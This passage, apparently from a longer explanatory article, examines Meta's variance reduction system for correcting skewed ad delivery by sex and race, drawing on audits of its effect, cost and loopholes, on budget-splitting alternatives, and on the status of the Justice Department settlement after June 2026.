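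This is good evidence that Meta did its arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence about who saw the ads. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer, Guidehouse, ran no ads of its own and had little means of checking the totals. Meta had also proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, with the Department's consent. Under the agreement, Guidehouse could request any information it needed to verify the targets, and a court could settle disputes. But the targets don't cover costs or the number of people reached, so Guidehouse had no reason to ask about either.

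Guidehouse found that a software fault, fixed in mid-January 2024, had made some samples of the eligible audience too small. It also found that Meta had left some ads out of its count because advertisers had labeled them as both housing and another category, even though the correction had run on them. Meta still passed after Guidehouse added these ads back. The results also varied with the probability Meta required before assigning a race, but Guidehouse accepted the 50% threshold as standard practice.

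### The same ad with and without the correction

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. Earlier paired-ad audits had compared two different ads, but this team ran the same ad twice, once with the correction and once without. They turned the correction on by labeling the ad as housing. Real housing ads must carry that label and so couldn't be run without the correction, so the team used six other ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. Six ads, two traits and three audiences made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

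The team targeted the two copies at separate random samples of North Carolina voters so that the copies would not compete for the same people. Other advertisers may therefore have affected the copies differently, so the team repeated each test on three audiences.

The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the correction, but with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for sex, because the variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 uncorrected ads.

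The team couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery of the corrected ads as the baseline. That makes the test partly circular, because it assumes the correction works on average. But the baseline of 42% Black and 58% white users was very close to the team's separate estimate for the accounts Meta had matched to their lists (43% and 57%), so the fall in variance by race is probably real.

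The results were much weaker for the kind of ad the parcel company would place. Meta had extended the system to job and credit ads voluntarily, without published targets. The team ran the hair product ad under each label and compared the audiences.

| Label on the hair product ad | Black share of the impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

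The housing label brought delivery close to the estimated baseline, while the other labels left it at least 13 points away. This comparison used one ad and covered only race, so it doesn't establish how well the system corrects job ads by sex. But it suggests Meta did more where a court was supervising it.

Across the 36 pairs, the correction also reduced the number of people an ad reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. Advertisers paid the extra cost, since Meta did not increase their budgets or lower its prices. A landlord with a fixed budget would reach a more representative but smaller audience.

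### What the terms allow

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads. They identify three weaknesses in the terms.

The settlement's variance measure is based on impressions rather than the number of people reached. If a platform shows a housing ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each group receives 100 impressions. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though only one woman saw the ad. The team recommends counting the people reached instead.

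The terms also allow leveling down, which means making groups equal by taking from the better-off group and giving nothing to the other. In the earlier auction example, the job ad appeared to 625 men and 325 women. A platform could remove the skew by showing it to 325 of each, and no woman would gain. In four of the team's six tests of the hair product ad, both groups saw less of the corrected version, which is some evidence of leveling down in practice. A rule against reducing total impressions would prevent the most obvious form.

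Finally, the targets count every ad above the minimum size equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet them by correcting small campaigns and leaving the largest ones uncorrected. To see how much this might matter, the team examined almost 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which together had 1.3 billion impressions. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed a variance of 10%, and the largest 19% of these ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions.

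The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do, and it shows only what the terms permit. The researchers have no evidence that Meta favored small campaigns. The reviewer could check for this by comparing the sizes of the ads that met the threshold with those that did not. Alternatively, the government could set separate targets for large and small ads.

### Splitting the budget instead

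Some of the extra cost may be unavoidable. If other advertisers bid more for women, reaching more women on the same budget means reaching fewer people overall. Imana and colleagues compared Meta's method with a much simpler one to find out whether Meta's cost more than it had to.

They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They then ran the same ad as a single $20 campaign with Meta's correction. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the divided budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. An advertiser can also understand a budget split far more easily than a hidden multiplier.

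But equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. If it costs $10 to reach 1,000 men and $12.50 to reach 1,000 women, and the parcel company spends $5 on each group, its ad reaches 500 men and 400 women. Moving 56 cents from the men's budget to the women's would bring it to about 444 of each, but someone would have to adjust the budgets again whenever prices changed.

American employers and landlords can't use this method themselves, because Meta's rules bar them from targeting ads by sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta do it for them, since it already divides budgets among ads to increase clicks. Meta would still have to estimate people's race, and it would have to place them in groups openly, which its present system avoids.

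### People whose sex the platform doesn't know

A budget split by sex leaves out anyone the platform can't classify. Corpus and Koenecke tried to solve this for the state agency whose Google ads for small businesses had reached mostly men. Google lets an advertiser target men, women, or either group together with users of unknown gender, but not the unknown group alone. The researchers therefore alternated between running a campaign for women beside one for men and unknown users, and running a campaign for men beside one for women and unknown users.

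The agency had two sets of ads that differed only in their goal, which was clicks for one set and conversions for the other. A conversion was a further click on the agency's website that suggested real interest. The table gives men's share of impressions among users whom Google labeled male or female.

| Goal | Original campaign | Campaigns for one sex only | Campaigns that added unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
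| Clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Including unknown users moved the first set only 0.3 points toward an even split, well within the margin of error. It did better with the second set, where targeting each sex alone had overshot an even split. Its cost was between those of the other two approaches. Part of the remaining skew arose because women cost more to reach and the agency spent almost exactly the same on men and women in the single-sex click campaigns. The split campaigns ran for six weeks in early 2025 and the originals for 31 weeks in 2024, so the season may also have affected the comparison.

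In the original campaigns, men clicked more often, while women were slightly more likely to use the website afterward, much as in the parcel company example. The audience was consistently more male when the goal was clicks, but had no consistent skew when the goal was conversions. An advertiser that selects a goal closer to what it wants may therefore avoid some skew without using data on anyone's sex.

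One study found that splitting cost less than Meta's correction, and the other found that it cost more than no correction. These findings are compatible, though they come from different platforms.

When Meta's system calculates an ad's variance by sex, it leaves out impressions among people of unknown sex. The ad could therefore stop reaching these people entirely without affecting its score. The system also leaves some people out of the race figures, including those whose ZIP code is unknown.

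The system can also miss disparities because it measures sex and race separately. Suppose the eligible audience is one quarter each Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and an ad reaches only Black men and white women, in equal numbers. The variance is zero for both sex and race, but no Black woman has seen the ad. Baumann found that constraints meant to make decisions fairer left some subgroups significantly worse off in some cases.

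### Using sex and race to correct for sex and race

To stop sex and race from affecting ad delivery, the variance reduction system first records users' sex and estimates their race. Many people find this strange, but a platform has to measure a difference to correct it. The main argument for using this data is that removing it didn't work. When Facebook removed sex and many of its proxies from Special Ad Audiences, the audiences stayed almost as skewed as before.

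That reply works better for sex than for race. Estimating race from surnames and ZIP codes misclassifies many people, and such errors generally make skew look smaller than it is. An ad that passes the 10% threshold on estimated race could fail it on actual race. The added noise makes the figures even harder to check, since Meta could attribute a discrepancy to it. Imana and colleagues also question whom the noise protects, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate.

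The model that adjusts the bids doesn't receive anyone's sex or race, but it can reduce the variance only because the embedding carries information about these traits. The model uses proxies in the strict sense, as its designers intended. Meta's defenders could say that the system never treats anyone by sex or race, but that describes only the model's inputs and is misleading about how it works.

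The method can therefore make mistakes about individuals even when it balances groups. In the truck video example, the optimizer showed the job ad to 400 men and 100 women who had the flag. A correction based only on the flag could balance the audience by giving half the impressions to people without it. The ad would then reach 250 men and 250 women, but half of the women who originally saw it would no longer see it, because they had the same viewing habits as most of the men. A model with a more detailed summary of each person would make fewer of these mistakes.

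Correcting a skew on purpose also carries the legal risk described earlier. A critic could call Meta's bid adjustments disparate treatment, because Meta makes them in response to sex and race.

Meta could defend its correction of housing ads by saying that the Justice Department required the system, but Meta chose to extend it to job and credit ads. A better defense is that the correction works in both directions. It would raise bids for women if a warehouse ad reached too few women, and for men if a childcare ad reached too few men. It gives neither sex a permanent advantage, and nobody loses the right to apply. A court might still object to any adjustment by group, however evenly it worked.

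### Whether the eligible audience is the right goal

The system is based on the assumption that an ad should reach the same mix of people as the advertiser targeted. This seems reasonable for a warehouse job that most adults could do, but less so for the forklift job, where an ad that reached exactly the licensed drivers would have a variance of 25%. Correcting that would mean showing the ad to women who couldn't take the job and leaving out men who could.

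One reply is that the targets leave room for such cases, because they tolerate small differences and exempt some ads. Another is that a platform rarely knows who holds a license. It can predict who is likely to click, but that is a poor substitute for knowing who is qualified. The objection also matters less for housing, the only category with binding targets, since renting a home seldom requires special skill. For jobs, a better baseline would be the people qualified to apply, if somebody could measure that group.

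Parity can also reduce the number of responses an advertiser gets. If men click more, a balanced audience will click less than a mostly male one, even when the platform predicts everyone's behavior perfectly. Corpus and Koenecke treat this as a genuine conflict between fairness and performance. How much it matters depends on the goal. In the parcel company example, an even split brought 7% fewer clicks but 3% more applications.

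Other advertisers might want a different mix. The state agency wanted to reach men and women in equal numbers to match the state's population, and another public body might care most about reaching Spanish speakers. Meta's system offers neither choice. It also gives more weight to people who see many ads, so someone who rarely uses Facebook hardly affects the baseline.

The most serious weakness is that the advertiser still determines who is eligible. Imana and colleagues ran ads under the housing label to lists of people they had uploaded, and the corrected audiences had the same racial makeup as the accounts Meta matched. A landlord who uploaded a list of almost all white people could therefore reach an almost entirely white audience with almost no variance, even with the system working as designed. To catch that landlord, an investigator would need a record of the list and how the landlord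 chose it, the kind of evidence that a log of the advertiser's settings could preserve.

### After June 2026

The settlement's term was due to end on June 27, 2026, and Meta does not appear to have announced whether the system still runs. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) described it as operating, but they wrote before that date. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026), published a month after that date, sets out Meta's latest changes for advertisers. Housing, employment and financial ads remain special categories, so that part of the arrangement is still in place, but the announcement doesn't mention the variance reduction system.

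It does describe one relevant change. For new ads in these categories, Meta now switches on Advantage+ Audience, a tool that automatically finds an ad's audience. Advertisers who have restricted the targeting must instead choose whether to use it. The more advertisers leave these decisions to Meta, the more the result depends on whether Meta still corrects delivery.

Public reporting stopped long before the settlement was due to expire. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest covering the period to August 2024. Five more four-month periods ended before the expiry date. Guidehouse may well have reported on them, since the agreement required it to send its findings to the Department and to Meta, but the agreement's reporting rules did not require anyone to publish those findings.

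Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta can now change or withdraw the system without breaching it. The government's promise not to sue ended with the settlement's term, so the government could in principle sue over later ads. But federal agencies are retreating from liability for effects, so a new case is more likely to come from a state or a private group. Either would probably have to start as Imana and colleagues did, by buying ads and counting who saw them.
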